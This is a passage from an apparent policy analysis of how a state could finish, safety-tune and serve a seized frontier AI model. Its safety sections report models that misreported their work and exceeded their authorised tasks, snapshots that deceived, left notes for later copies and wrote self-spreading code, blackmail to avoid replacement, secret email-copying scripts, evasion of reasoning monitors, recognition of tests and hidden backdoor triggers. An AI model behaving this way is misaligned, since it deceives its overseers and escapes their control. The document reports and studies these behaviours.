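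Training a model to be more capable can also make it behave worse. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in some tests the model did not accurately disclose what it had done, and that it tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that it had also become better at finishing complex tasks. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, described a trade-off between keeping an agent inside its limits and letting it push through obstacles. For a state, the inaccurate reports might be the worse problem, because an intelligence officer who cannot trust an agent's account of its work has to check all of that work, which removes much of the benefit.

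### What early versions of a released model did

Developers rarely publish how a model behaved before its training was finished. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 is an exception. The early snapshots it describes could already follow instructions, so they had presumably been trained beyond the base-model stage.

The earliest snapshots were often incoherent. They behaved differently from one conversation to the next and played characters with various goals, many of them undesirable. When Anthropic's staff asked them about their goals, the answers ranged from spreading particular internet memes to ending human civilisation. Many snapshots also followed harmful system prompts too readily, and some helped plan terrorist attacks when testers asked. Anthropic needed several rounds of extra training to largely fix this, and one remedy was to restore a dataset it had accidentally left out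 of training.

Anthropic could compare the snapshots with its earlier models and knew which data it had meant to use. A state with a small laboratory, working with someone else's model, would have neither advantage and might mistake the same fault for the model's normal behaviour.

Anthropic also gave an early snapshot to Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception. Apollo found that the snapshot engaged in strategic deception more than any other leading model it had studied. In some tests the snapshot forged legal documents, left hidden notes for later copies of itself and tried to write self-spreading programs. These attempts would probably have failed in practice, but Apollo advised against using the snapshot even inside Anthropic.

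These results have limits. In most of its tests, Apollo told the model to pursue a goal "at any cost", and Anthropic attributes much of the behaviour to the snapshot being too willing to follow instructions. Nobody repeated the same tests on the finished model, although Anthropic believes from similar tests that it behaves about as well as other released models. The finished model still tried to blackmail an engineer in 84% of trials of a scenario that left it no other way to avoid replacement.

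### When narrow training spreads

A state that adapts a base model for its own purposes will probably train it on material that a company would avoid, such as cyberattacks or propaganda. Research suggests that such training can cause emergent misalignment, in which a model that learns one narrow bad habit also misbehaves on unrelated questions. Betley and colleagues first reported this in 2025, after they fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that it expressed a willingness to harm people.

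Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) ran the broadest replication so far in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, testing GPT-4o and 12 open models. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, then had both complete 240 neutral sentences. Another model scored each completion from 0 to 10 for how well it agreed with human values. Any fine-tuning can alter a model a little, so the gap between the two copies' scores measures how much of the change comes from the insecure code. Given "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", the copy trained on secure code wrote "end the friendship", while the copy trained on insecure code described threatening the person with a gun.

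Only two of the 12 open models showed a clear effect in both of two training runs. Both had more than 200 billion parameters, and a seized frontier model would probably also be above that size. The base version of one of them, DeepSeek-V3.1, was less affected than the finished version:

| Model | Gap in the first run | Gap in the second run |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, finished | 3.1 points | 4.4 points |
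| DeepSeek-V3.1, base | 1.3 points (not significant) | 2.3 points |

Schreiber and Goldstein found that models with better initial scores fell further. This may explain the difference, because a base model has less good behaviour to lose. Their remedy is to stop the fine-tuning early. In five of the seven runs that showed an effect, an earlier version of the model had learned at least 90% of the coding task without misbehaving elsewhere. A state could do the same, but only if it tested for broad misbehaviour throughout fine-tuning.

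*An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the effect but found it very sensitive to superficial features of the training data. Earlier work had suggested that a little corrective training quickly restores good behaviour, but most of that apparent recovery disappeared when the paper controlled for response length. So a state should not count on a quick repair.

The pretrained model also seems to influence the results of later fine-tuning. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues could predict a model's scores after narrow fine-tuning from its internal activity beforehand, even when they measured that activity in the pretrained version. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes how Tice and colleagues tested four mixtures of pretraining data. Emergent misalignment appeared with all four, including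 the one that gave the best-behaved model at the start. Careful pretraining by the partners would therefore not protect the state from mistakes in its own fine-tuning.

It is less clear that this applies to a government's purposes. Schreiber and Goldstein warn that a defence ministry could tune a model to refuse less and end up with one that deceives its users, but they did not test that case. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) treats weakened refusals and emergent misalignment as separate failures, which is a reason for caution about the example. The nearest parallel to political tuning is a medical version of Schreiber and Goldstein's experiment, in which models became less truthful in general. Early stopping avoided this in 67% of cases. A state that trained its model to give false answers on a few approved subjects could make it less truthful on others.

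### Whether the holder could find planted behaviour

The partners might also have hidden something in the model. Banerjee suggests that a developer could train a model to respond in a distinctive way to a secret passphrase, so the developer could recognise a stolen copy. This would reveal the theft only if the state let outsiders use the model. The same technique could hide sabotage, such as slightly wrong answers whenever a certain phrase appears.

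The state could not find such a phrase by trying every possibility. If the model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, there are 10^25 possible five-token passphrases, and testing them all at a million per second would take about 300 billion years. If the state had also seized the training text, it could search it for strange recurring strings, although this would fail if the trigger were an ordinary phrase. Further training might weaken the hidden behaviour, but the state could not confirm this without knowing the trigger.

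Planting a trigger in a shared run would be difficult, however. Every partner's copy would have the same behaviour, and the text used to plant it would pass through several sites whose operators could inspect it. A saboteur would also need to get the trigger into the model's input. Running the model on an isolated internal network makes this harder, but the model still reads documents from outside.

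Behaviour that depends on context can arise without anyone planting it. An early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4 sometimes took on the character of a deceptive AI from Anthropic's published research, probably because transcripts of that research were in its training text. Anthropic recognised the character because it had written the experiment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* cites a 2026 study by Dubiński and colleagues in which three standard remedies made misbehaviour rarer, but certain contexts still triggered it, including some harmless-looking prompts.

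Tests are also becoming less informative. Bengio and colleagues found that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so dangerous abilities could go undetected. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra, released by November 2026, showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* reports claims by unnamed sources that some unreleased models conceal their reasoning. A half-trained base model is unlikely to do this, but the agent that the state builds from it might.

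No one seems to have publicly tested whether one developer can find planted behaviour in another's frontier model. The state could probably rule out crude faults but would have to treat the rest as unknown. It could still limit any damage by controlling what the model can access.

### Whether a state needs less assurance than a company

A company releases its model to millions of strangers and answers to customers, courts and regulators. A state could limit a seized model to a few hundred vetted staff on an isolated network, have a person approve each action, and tolerate failures that would ruin a product. Some of OpenAI's results support this approach. In preliminary experiments on ExploitGym, giving its agents the system prompt and surrounding software of a released product cut their tendency to break into systems outside the task by more than 99%, without further training. A second model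 that reviewed risky actions before they took place would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in the runs that OpenAI checked.

These measures depend on the model already following instructions fairly well, so they would add little to a raw base model. The Hugging Face incident also happened during limited internal use, when only a small number of OpenAI's staff were using the prototype in an environment meant to contain it. OpenAI has since said that it will apply stricter alignment standards to intermediate checkpoints that never leave the company. According to thezvi, its controls on internal work with GPT-6.2 Astra also resemble those for customers.

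A state can accept more risk, but that does not make failures rarer. If its agents had severe lapses as often as GPT-6 Astra did in OpenAI's simulation, 10,000 tasks a week would produce about six severe lapses, and some would probably affect the state's own networks. The argument for less assurance is therefore strong for a model that only writes text but weak for an agent with access to important systems.

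### How long a minimal and a careful version would take

No developer has published how long safety tuning takes on its own, so the estimates below are judgements. They don't include the time needed for general post-training.

| Version | What it includes | Host with a leading laboratory | Host with a small laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Text-only tool for vetted staff: handling of conflicting instructions, a short list of refusals, basic tests | 1 to 2 weeks | 3 to 6 weeks |
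| Careful | Agent with tools: scope training, secure test environments, thousands of simulated tasks, repeated repairs | 2 to 3 months | 6 months or more |

The minimal version takes little time because it needs little computing. A state's own safety examples would be a small fraction of the size of Arcee's fine-tuning collection, which needs only hours of training. The rest of the time goes into writing rules and examples and testing the result. The estimate for the small laboratory is longer because it assumes the laboratory would have to learn how to do this.

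The careful version rests mainly on two intervals at OpenAI. After the July incident, the company paused some of its frontier training for two weeks to strengthen its infrastructure and alignment training. It held back a larger reinforcement learning run until 28 August, as it explains in its account of preparing Astra for release. That was 39 days after it had linked its agents to the break-in. The second interval, between the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra and the release of GPT-6.2 Astra, was under eight weeks, and it is not clear how much of it OpenAI spent on alignment. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work, so eight weeks did not solve the problem.

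Both intervals come from a company with existing tests, monitoring software and experienced staff. A state would need many test tasks of its own. If an agent completes n independent tasks without a severe lapse, testers can be 95% confident that its true lapse rate is below about 3/n. In OpenAI's simulation, GPT-6 Astra had about one lapse in 1,600 tasks. To show with the same confidence that its agent was at least as reliable, the state would need about 4,800 realistic tasks without a lapse. Every serious failure would mean more training and a new round of tests.

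Repairs can also introduce new faults. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that in autumn 2026 an OpenAI agent wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. OpenAI suspects that the behaviour came from training meant to make its models resist prompt injection.

A state could do much of the careful version alongside reinforcement learning, so the added delay might be shorter than the table suggests. It would need to have the monitoring and test environments ready before reinforcement learning starts. If it added them afterwards, it might have to repeat part of the training, because the model would already have received rewards for going around restrictions.

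## Serving the model: chips, software and power

When training ends, the model is a set of files on a disk. To run it, the state needs enough chip memory to hold the parameters, enough computing power to serve its users, and software that divides the work among many chips. In the hypothetical example, the state holds a site with 100,000 chips. This is far more than an internal tool needs, but a service for a large public could occupy the whole site. Software and spare parts are harder to secure than the chips.

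### Fitting the parameters into memory

A chip calculates quickly only with numbers in its own fast memory. In a mixture-of-experts model, the router may send the next token to any expert, and loading that expert from disk would take too long. The chips therefore have to keep every parameter in fast memory. The memory needed is the number of parameters times the bytes per parameter.

Trinity Large has about 400 billion parameters, which take up 400 GB at one byte each. *FastKernels* (2026), a benchmark of low-level chip software, describes a server with eight Nvidia H200 chips, each with 141 GB of memory. The model fits on one such server, which has 1,128 GB in total, with 728 GB to spare. A frontier model may be much larger, although developers rarely publish the size. A hypothetical model with 5 trillion parameters would need 5,000 GB, or 36 H200 chips, for its parameters alone. Since the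 chips come eight to a server, the state would use five servers, with 40 chips and 640 GB to spare.

Engineers can shrink these numbers through quantisation, storing each parameter in fewer bits. Developers often train in 16-bit precision and serve in 8-bit or 4-bit.

| Bits per parameter | 400 billion parameters | 5 trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 800 GB, 6 chips | 10,000 GB, 71 chips |
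| 8 | 400 GB, 3 chips | 5,000 GB, 36 chips |
| 4 | 200 GB, 2 chips | 2,500 GB, 18 chips |

Four bits can represent only 16 values, so engineers divide the parameters into small blocks and give each block its own scale. The rounding can still make the model worse, so the state would have to retest it. NVIDIA reports that 4-bit models met the minimum accuracy required in speed tests. DeepSeek released its 1.6-trillion-parameter V4 Pro model in both 8-bit and 4-bit versions. NVIDIA's public instructions, *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813*, explain how to run the 4-bit version on only eight GB200 chips, with contexts of just over a million tokens.

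Older chips benefit less from 4-bit numbers. *FastKernels* reports that one model's 4-bit routines could not run on the H200, because those routines require Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200. A state with older chips can store the parameters in 4 bits and calculate in 8, which saves memory but does not reduce the arithmetic. LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026) includes results for this arrangement with the model's experts spread over 16 and 32 chips.

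### The memory cost of long contexts

For each token it processes, the model computes intermediate values, called keys and values, that it needs again for every later token. Serving software stores these in the KV cache so that the chips don't have to recalculate them. The cache grows with the length of each conversation and the number of conversations under way.

Its size per token depends on the model's attention, the part that draws on earlier tokens. According to slides by Tan, DeepSeek V3 needs 70 KB per token, up to 93.3% less than standard attention, which implies about 1,045 KB for the standard design. NDTV Profit's *IPO-Bound DeepSeek Launches V4.1-Flash As Smallest Model In New AI Architecture* reports that DeepSeek says its later V4.1 Flash model needs 890 bytes per token, compared with 3,514 for the previous Flash model.

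Agents have especially long contexts because they keep their instructions, the files they have opened and the results of earlier commands. *InferenceX Articles*, from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, describes a test made from recorded programming sessions, with a median input of 140,000 tokens. The table applies that length to the 640 GB left over in the 40-chip group.

| Attention design | Cache per token | Cache for one agent | Agents that fit in 640 GB |
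|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1,045 KB | 146 GB | 4 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 70 KB | 9.8 GB | 65 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.89 KB | 0.12 GB | About 5,100 |

All three figures come from models much smaller than 5 trillion parameters, and a larger model would probably need more per token. The partners would have chosen the attention design before the run began, so the state could not change it without further training. It could limit context length, or move the caches of agents waiting for a command to finish into cheaper memory.

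Keeping the caches also saves a lot of computation, because an agent sends nearly the same text again at every step. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026) reports that inputs to DeepSeek's live service on Huawei chips averaged about 98,000 tokens, and that 97.2% of input tokens were already in the cache. Each chip processed about 26,000 new input tokens a second, so it could handle about 930,000 a second in total, counting cached ones. That is about 36 times the load it could have handled without the cache.

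### Batching, and how many chips a fleet needs

The chips have to read all the active parameters from memory to produce each token. If they process many conversations together, in a batch, a single read serves all of them. Each user waits a little longer, but the chips produce far more tokens in total.

SemiAnalysis' *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on DeepSeek R1 670B* measured this on 36 chips. With four requests at a time, each user received 286 tokens a second and the system processed 61 tokens a second per chip. With 24 requests at a time, each user still received 222, and the system processed 275 per chip. Very fast answers require many more chips for the same total output. In another SemiAnalysis comparison, raising the speed for each user from about 25 to 260 tokens a second cut the output of each chip from about 5,900 to 200 tokens a second.

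Suppose the state wants 30,000 agents working at once, each writing 50 tokens a second, for a total of 1.5 million tokens a second. If a 40-chip group running the 5-trillion-parameter model produces 10,000 tokens a second, it can serve 200 agents. The state would then need 150 groups, or 6,000 chips, which is 6% of those at its site. Memory would be tight. Each agent would have 3.2 GB for its cache, enough for only about 46,000 tokens at DeepSeek V3's 70 KB per token. Storing the parameters in 4 bits each would raise this to about 224,000 tokens.

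The throughput of 10,000 tokens a second, or 250 per chip, is an assumption. Nobody seems to have published a measured speed for a model of this size, but MLPerf, the industry's standard speed test, covers smaller ones. NVIDIA published results from version 5.1, and StorageReview reports that in version 6.0, 288 Blackwell Ultra chips produced 1,555,110 tokens a second on DeepSeek-R1, almost exactly what the 30,000 agents need.

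| Model | Active parameters per token | Tokens per second per chip | Chips for 30,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical 5-trillion-parameter model, assumed speed | Not specified | 250 | 6,000 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, version 5.1 | 405 billion | 170 | About 8,800 |
| DeepSeek-R1, version 5.1 | 37 billion | 2,907 | About 520 |
| DeepSeek-R1, version 6.0 | 37 billion | 5,400 | About 280 |

Speed depends mainly on the number of active parameters. Llama is smaller than DeepSeek-R1 but much slower, because it uses all of its parameters for every token. If the hypothetical model activated 3% of its parameters, as DeepSeek V4 Pro does, it would use about 150 billion per token, four times as many as R1. Dividing R1's version 6.0 speed on a Blackwell Ultra chip by four gives about 1,300 tokens a second, so the state would need about 1,150 chips. NVIDIA puts the generation that includes the H200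 at about a fifth of Blackwell Ultra's speed on R1. Dividing the version 5.1 result by four and then by five gives about 140 tokens a second, so the state would need about 10,700 chips of that generation.

The assumed 6,000 is therefore plausible but somewhat optimistic for H200 chips, and far too high for the newest ones. The version 5.1 test on R1 also required only 12.5 tokens a second for each user, a quarter of what the agents need, so real fleets would have to be larger than this scaling suggests. Most internal uses would be much smaller, though. 300 analysts with one agent each would need 15,000 tokens a second, which two groups, or 80 chips, could supply at the assumed speed.

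Power would not limit this fleet. An H200 draws up to 700 watts, so 6,000 of them draw about 4 megawatts, and perhaps twice that with the rest of the servers and the cooling. The site already powers nearly 17 times as many chips. Electricity matters more over several years, because newer chips do much more with the same amount. In its own test with DeepSeek-R1, CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia's chips, measured ten times as many tokens per megawatt on the newer Vera Rubin system as on the GB200, at the same speed for each user. A state cut off from new chips would pay more for each answer than its rivals.

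### The software that anyone can download

Two free programs, vLLM and SGLang, handle most of the tasks in serving a large model. They divide the parameters between chips, form batches, manage the cache and accept requests from other programs. According to Nvidia, both had instructions for running DeepSeek V4 available on the day of its release. In December 2026 DeepSeek also published DeepInfer, the software behind its own commercial service. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that DeepInfer supports both Huawei's Ascend chips and Nvidia's Blackwell.

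Free software works well only for designs that its programmers know. DeepSeek V4 stores its cache in several compressed forms that must stay consistent with one another, which broke the usual way of reusing a cache. LMSYS (2026), the organisation behind SGLang, describes a new caching method written for this model. Performance also takes time to improve. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) reports that measured speed improved a hundredfold within 26 days.

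DeepSeek had published its design, and many engineers outside the company worked on it. A state with a secret model of unusual design would have to do this work alone. If it had seized the training software, it would have the complete calculation from input to prediction. Its engineers could use that software to generate text slowly from the first day and to check that a faster program gives the same results. With only the parameters, they would have to reconstruct the calculation from the names and shapes of the blocks of numbers, and a small mistake might leave a model that runs but performs badly.

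The fastest programs require the most specialised work. TileRT, which runs the model as one continuous program on the chip, reached 340 tokens a second for a single user on eight B200 chips, nearly twice the best earlier result in SemiAnalysis' data for the same kind of request. It supports only a few models and specific driver versions, and each server handles one request at a time. A state has little reason to use it for an internal tool.

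### Depending on the chip maker

The free programs run on top of firmware, drivers and low-level libraries from the chip maker, and the seized site already has working versions. If the maker withheld updates, spare parts and support, the chips would normally keep running, but the state would have to check whether the maker had built in a remote lock.

Serving copes with failures better than training does. One failed server may stop a whole training run, but in a serving fleet it disables only one group out of 150, and the state can send that group's users to another. The site also has many more chips than the fleet needs. If a tenth of the working chips failed each year and nobody replaced any, about 35,000 of the original 100,000 would still work after ten years. Shared parts such as network switches and cooling pumps are a greater danger, because one failure can stop many chips.

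A freeze on updates would leave the state with a slower, less reliable system. Arcee AI needed firmware updates to reduce the faults in its new chips, and a site seized soon after installation might be stuck with such faults. New serving software may also require a new driver. 聯合新聞網's *DeepSeek開源華為昇騰生產級推理程式碼 已跑起DeepSeek V4.1* reports that DeepInfer needs version 9.3 of Huawei's own software layer to run on Ascend chips. Software improvements can bring large gains in speed. TecnoAndroid's *Huawei Ascend 950DT* reports that DeepSeek raised the output of each Ascend 950DT chip from 2,469 to about 6,800 tokens a second by rewriting software and spreading the model's experts over 64 chips instead of 32.

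Throughput also depends on how the site connects its chips. A GB200 rack links 72 chips closely, while a B200 server links eight and relies on a slower network between servers. On DeepSeek-R1, SemiAnalysis measured up to 4.4 times as much throughput per chip on the rack. If the partners had sized a model's experts for such a rack, the model could be slow on ordinary servers elsewhere in the country.

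The parameters are numbers that any sufficiently large group of chips could use. But if the partners had built the model for a chip that the state does not otherwise own, moving it would mean converting number formats and rewriting the routines tuned for speed. Huawei's Ascend 910C, for example, has no built-in support for the 8-bit format in which DeepSeek trains its models. DeepSeek has had to convert its models to another 8-bit format to run them on the 910C, according to Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*. The newer 950 series supports the original format.

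The new chips may also be slower. DeepSeek's live figures, reported in Zaobao's *DeepSeek公开华为晶片推理数据 国产算力商业化提速*, show that an Ascend 950DT earns about 37% as much per hour as an unnamed rival chip at the same prices. TecnoAndroid puts its output speed at about 30% of a GB200's. A state that switched would need roughly three Ascend chips for each GB200, and those figures come from a leading laboratory that had worked closely with the chip maker. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, argue that neither company could have done this alone, because Huawei needed a frontier laboratory's models and engineers, and DeepSeek needed chips. A host with a small laboratory would have to find a supplier willing to do most of the adaptation for it, and would then depend on a different chip maker.

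### Ord's argument that stolen weights are worth less

Reasoning models improve their answers by writing long chains of thought, which takes more computing each time someone uses them. Toby Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, argues that this lowers the value of stolen weights. Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, starts from a rule of thumb that combines pretraining with computing at the time of use (inference):

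effective pretraining = P + 0.7 × I

P and I count the tenfold increases in pretraining and in inference. A hundredfold increase in inference is two tenfold increases, so it adds 1.4, which is equivalent to about 25 times as much pretraining. If pretraining stops growing and developers get their gains from more inference instead, the weights will contain only the part of the ability that came from pretraining, and a thief will have to spend inference compute on every question to get the rest.

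If each task took a hundred times as many tokens, the 6,000 chips that could run 30,000 agents would do the work of only 300 agents. Heavy use takes a lot of compute even without such an increase. In Ord's simplified formula, running a model takes as much compute as pretraining it once the model has written as many tokens as it was trained on, about 10 trillion for a model of GPT-4's class. The 30,000 agents would write that many in 77 days.

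Ord leaves out constant factors. Training takes about three times as much arithmetic per token as generating text does, which would extend the period to about 230 days. But chips reach a lower share of their peak speed in inference than in training, as Denain and Wu note, so inference would match training in chip time sooner than that.

This argument applies strongly to a thief with a stolen file and no data centre. It is weaker for a host state that has seized the chips along with the weights and can use 6% of them as a large internal fleet. The argument also holds only if most of the extra computing happens when people use the model. Ord considers the possibility that developers instead use long reasoning during training to create better data, then train the model to reach the same answers without that reasoning. The finished weights would then contain more of the ability and be worth more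 to steal, though a mid-run checkpoint would still lack most of it.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* (2026) replies to a later post by Ord about the cost of inference. Epoch AI accepts that new abilities are often expensive at first, but estimates that the cost of reaching a given ability level falls by a factor of "very roughly" five to ten a year. For example, a score of about 27% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, took about 43 million tokens with OpenAI's o4-mini in April 2025. GPT-5.2 reached it in December with about 5 million tokens, at roughly a third of the cost. Epoch AI attributes the trend to smaller models trained on the reasoning of larger ones, more concise reasoning, better serving software and better chips. It adds that benchmarks may exaggerate the fall, because small models trained this way do unusually well on them and seem more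 brittle elsewhere.

Epoch's reply applies more to the developers than to a state with seized weights, because the saving in the FrontierMath example came from replacing one model with a better one. A state that kept its model unchanged would benefit only from better software, and from better chips if someone would sell them. It could get some of the other savings by training a smaller model on the seized model's answers, but that would require another training project. Ord's concern about running costs therefore seems the better guide for the first year or so, although a state that wants a few hundred or a few thousand agents could afford those costs.

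### Internal use without a public service

A public service needs far more computing. If 100 million people each asked for ten answers a day, at 2,000 tokens per answer including the reasoning, the model would have to write 2 trillion tokens a day, or about 23 million a second. At the assumed 250 tokens a second per chip, that would take about 93,000 chips, before allowing for busy hours. That is nearly the whole site, so the state would have few chips left for further training. A country with 5 million users would need only about 4,600 chips, so a small state with a large site could serve its own population.

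A public service's other requirements shrink less when it has fewer users. The state would need systems that spread requests over thousands of chips, move caches between them and recover from failures at any hour. DeepInfer does not include all of these parts, and 聯合新聞網 notes that an operator has to add its own cache system and load balancing. The state would also need refusal rules and political tuning, which an internal tool mostly doesn't need.

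An internal tool avoids most of this. A few hundred staff can wait in a queue, put up with an outage and leave long jobs to run overnight in large batches, which use the chips most efficiently. A host with a leading laboratory could probably have a seized model working for its staff within days. A host with a small laboratory might take two to six weeks if free software supports the model's design, and several months if it does not. These times are judgements, because no developer has published how long it took to serve someone else's unreleased model.

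A developer can have a model and still struggle to offer it widely, as DeepSeek did. When it released V4 in April 2026, it warned that throughput would be limited until the second half of the year, when it expected Huawei's new chips, according to the South China Morning Post. By December, a single DeepSeek cluster was handling 155 trillion tokens a day for the smaller V4.1 Flash, according to Global Times' *DeepSeek announces open-sourcing inference framework DeepInfer to reduce compute costs, energy consumption*. Most of those tokens were presumably cached input. The 30,000 agents in the example would write about 130 billion tokens a day.

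## Adding up the time, and the moving frontier

Several teams can work on the seized model at once, so the total time depends on the longest chain of steps that must happen in order. In the hypothetical example, a host seizes a site of 100,000 chips when a run of 10^27 FLOP is 60% complete. The chain takes about three months for a host with a leading laboratory that stops pretraining early, and about eight months for a host with a small laboratory that finishes the run. Both figures are optimistic. Meanwhile, the developers keep training from their own copies, and the models that anyone can download keep improving.

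### What can overlap and what has to wait

Serving software depends on the model's number of layers, block sizes and attention design, all of which the partners settled before the run began. The state's engineers can therefore load the seized checkpoint on the first day, get it running on a few servers, and swap in the finished parameters months later.

Much of the post-training work can also start while pretraining continues. Staff can write examples, build programming environments and check graders. Testing an environment requires a model that can attempt the tasks. The raw checkpoint is bad at this, but a freely downloadable assistant is good enough to show whether a grader works. Rehearsing on an annealed copy of the checkpoint would also show how the seized model itself responds, but making that copy would delay the main run by 23 days.

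The final fine-tuning and reinforcement learning have to come after the base model is finished. Both adjust parameters from a particular starting point, and adjustments made to an early copy may not fit the model after it has trained on trillions more tokens. Context extension has to come before reinforcement learning on long tasks, because an agent can't practise on a task that doesn't fit in its context. Reliability tests come last, since any later change to the model would make their results outdated.

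A host with a small laboratory saves roughly five to twelve weeks by overlapping the work, because it would otherwise leave serving (two to six weeks) and minimal safety tuning (three to six weeks) until after everything else.

### Two schedules and their assumptions

Both schedules use the same assumptions:

- The state has a complete, readable checkpoint, the training code and the text that the run had not yet used, and it restarts the site on the first day.
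- All 100,000 chips keep working at 30% utilisation, and training never has to go back to an earlier checkpoint.
- Annealing takes a tenth of the computation already spent, and includes the context extension.
- Post-training takes 60 days at a leading laboratory and 90 days at a small one, with the whole site available for it.
- Serving and minimal safety tuning overlap with the other steps.
- Nobody cuts off the site's power, spare parts or staff.

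The leading laboratory anneals for 23 days and post-trains for 60, so it has a working model on day 83. The small laboratory pretrains for 156 days and post-trains for 90, so it has a working model on day 246.

The 60 days are close to the 64 that Arcee AI took to get from its lightly trained preview to a reasoning model. They are generous to the state in one respect, because they equal only about 15% of the roughly 390 days the site would need to pretrain the whole model from scratch, while Arcee may have used about 45% of its own pretraining chip time. The 90 days are more doubtful. They could be enough for a tool that only writes text, but careful safety work on an agent would probably take a small laboratory six months or more.

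The state would know how many chips it had and how far the run had got. It would have to guess its utilisation and the length of post-training, and these two affect the total most. The table gives the total in days for several values of each.

| Case | Post-training | 15% utilisation | 30% utilisation | 35% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading laboratory, stops early | 60 days | 107 | 83 | 80 |
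| Leading laboratory, stops early | 120 days | 167 | 143 | 140 |
| Small laboratory, finishes the run | 90 days | 402 | 246 | 224 |
| Small laboratory, finishes the run | 180 days | 492 | 336 | 314 |

The leading laboratory's schedule depends mostly on post-training. Doubling post-training time adds 60 days to the total, while halving utilisation adds only 24. For the small laboratory, halving utilisation adds 156 days and doubling post-training time adds 90. Since a small laboratory could well start near 15% utilisation, a total of thirteen months is as believable as eight.

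The result for each finish line follows from the same numbers:

| Finish line | Host with a leading laboratory | Host with a small laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Internal tool | 83 days, stopping early | 113 to 137 days, stopping early |
| Finished-system parity | 216 days on the seized site alone | At least 246 days, and probably not reached |
| Frontier parity | Only with about as many chips as the developers have | Out of reach |

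A small laboratory would probably not reach parity with the finished system even after completing the run, because it would also have to match the developers' post-training. A leading laboratory could reach parity much sooner by adding chips from its other data centres. With all five of the partners' sites, it would need 31 days for pretraining and 91 days in total.

### What smaller state programmes have trained

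The United Arab Emirates (UAE) is a good test of the small-laboratory case, because it has two state-backed model programmes and hosts large foreign data centres. The older programme is Falcon, from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute. *Sovereign AI in a Hybrid World* (Chavez, 2024) notes that the institute pretrained its models from scratch and used about 256 Nvidia H100 chips for the latest at the time. The seized site has about 390 times as many chips.

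Falcon has since moved towards small, specialised models. Gulf News' *New Abu Dhabi AI models speak Emirati, transcribe six languages* describes a 7-billion-parameter language model for the Emirati dialect, a 1.6-billion-parameter speech model and a model that reads Arabic documents. In WAM's *UAE research innovations strengthen national AI capabilities* (2026), the institute's chief researcher, Hakim Hacid, presents Falcon as proof that advanced AI does not need vast computing resources. This strategy may be sensible, but it gives the staff no practice in running 100,000 chips.

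The other programme is much closer to the frontier. The Institute of Foundation Models (IFM) runs it from MBZUAI, Abu Dhabi's Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. Its K2 models are unrelated to Moonshot's Kimi K2. *K2-V2* (K2 Team, 2025), a technical report dated 2 December 2025, presents a base model that IFM built from scratch and claims that the model approaches the performance of Alibaba's much larger Qwen3-235B. Eight weeks later, MBZUAI (2026) announced K2 Think V2, a 70-billion-parameter reasoning model built on that base.

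That 56-day interval suggests such a team could finish post-training in 90 days. But IFM had built reasoning, long contexts and tool use into its base model throughout training, and a mid-run checkpoint would mostly lack these. IFM also knew its own model, and the companies G42 and Cerebras took part in the release.

In September 2026 IFM released six K2 Horizon models, the largest with 375 billion parameters, of which 23 billion are active for any one token. According to MBZUAI (2026), IFM was founded in May 2025, so a state-backed laboratory went from its founding to a large mixture-of-experts model in 16 months. IFM's *K2-Horizon-375B-A23B-FP8* reports that the flagship matched or beat Nvidia's larger Nemotron 3 Ultra on every test with results for both. The flagship trailed three closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic. It scored 70.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of work at a computer's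 command line, while they scored 75.7% to 80.9%. On CritPt, a test of research-level physics, it scored 8.6% and they scored 16.9% to 22.9%.

Independent testing also puts K2 Horizon well below the frontier. Artificial Analysis' *Análisis de inteligencia, rendimiento y precio de K2 Horizon 375B A23B* gives the flagship 31 points on the firm's Intelligence Index, compared with a median of 18 for open models of similar size. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had a score of 53 on the same index in September.

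Elsewhere, states have often adapted other people's models. As Chavez describes, Singapore spent about $52 million on its SEA-LION project, which began by pretraining models of 3 billion to 7 billion parameters from scratch. Its second version started from Meta's Llama 3 and its third from Google's Gemma 2. Taiwan built its TAIDE models on Llama for $7.4 million, and Sweden also based some of its models on Llama. This was the position in late 2024, and a few programmes have grown a lot since. The Japanese project behind LLM-jp-4 trained its 2026 models on about 10.5 trillion tokens each, more than ten times what Singapore used for its first models.

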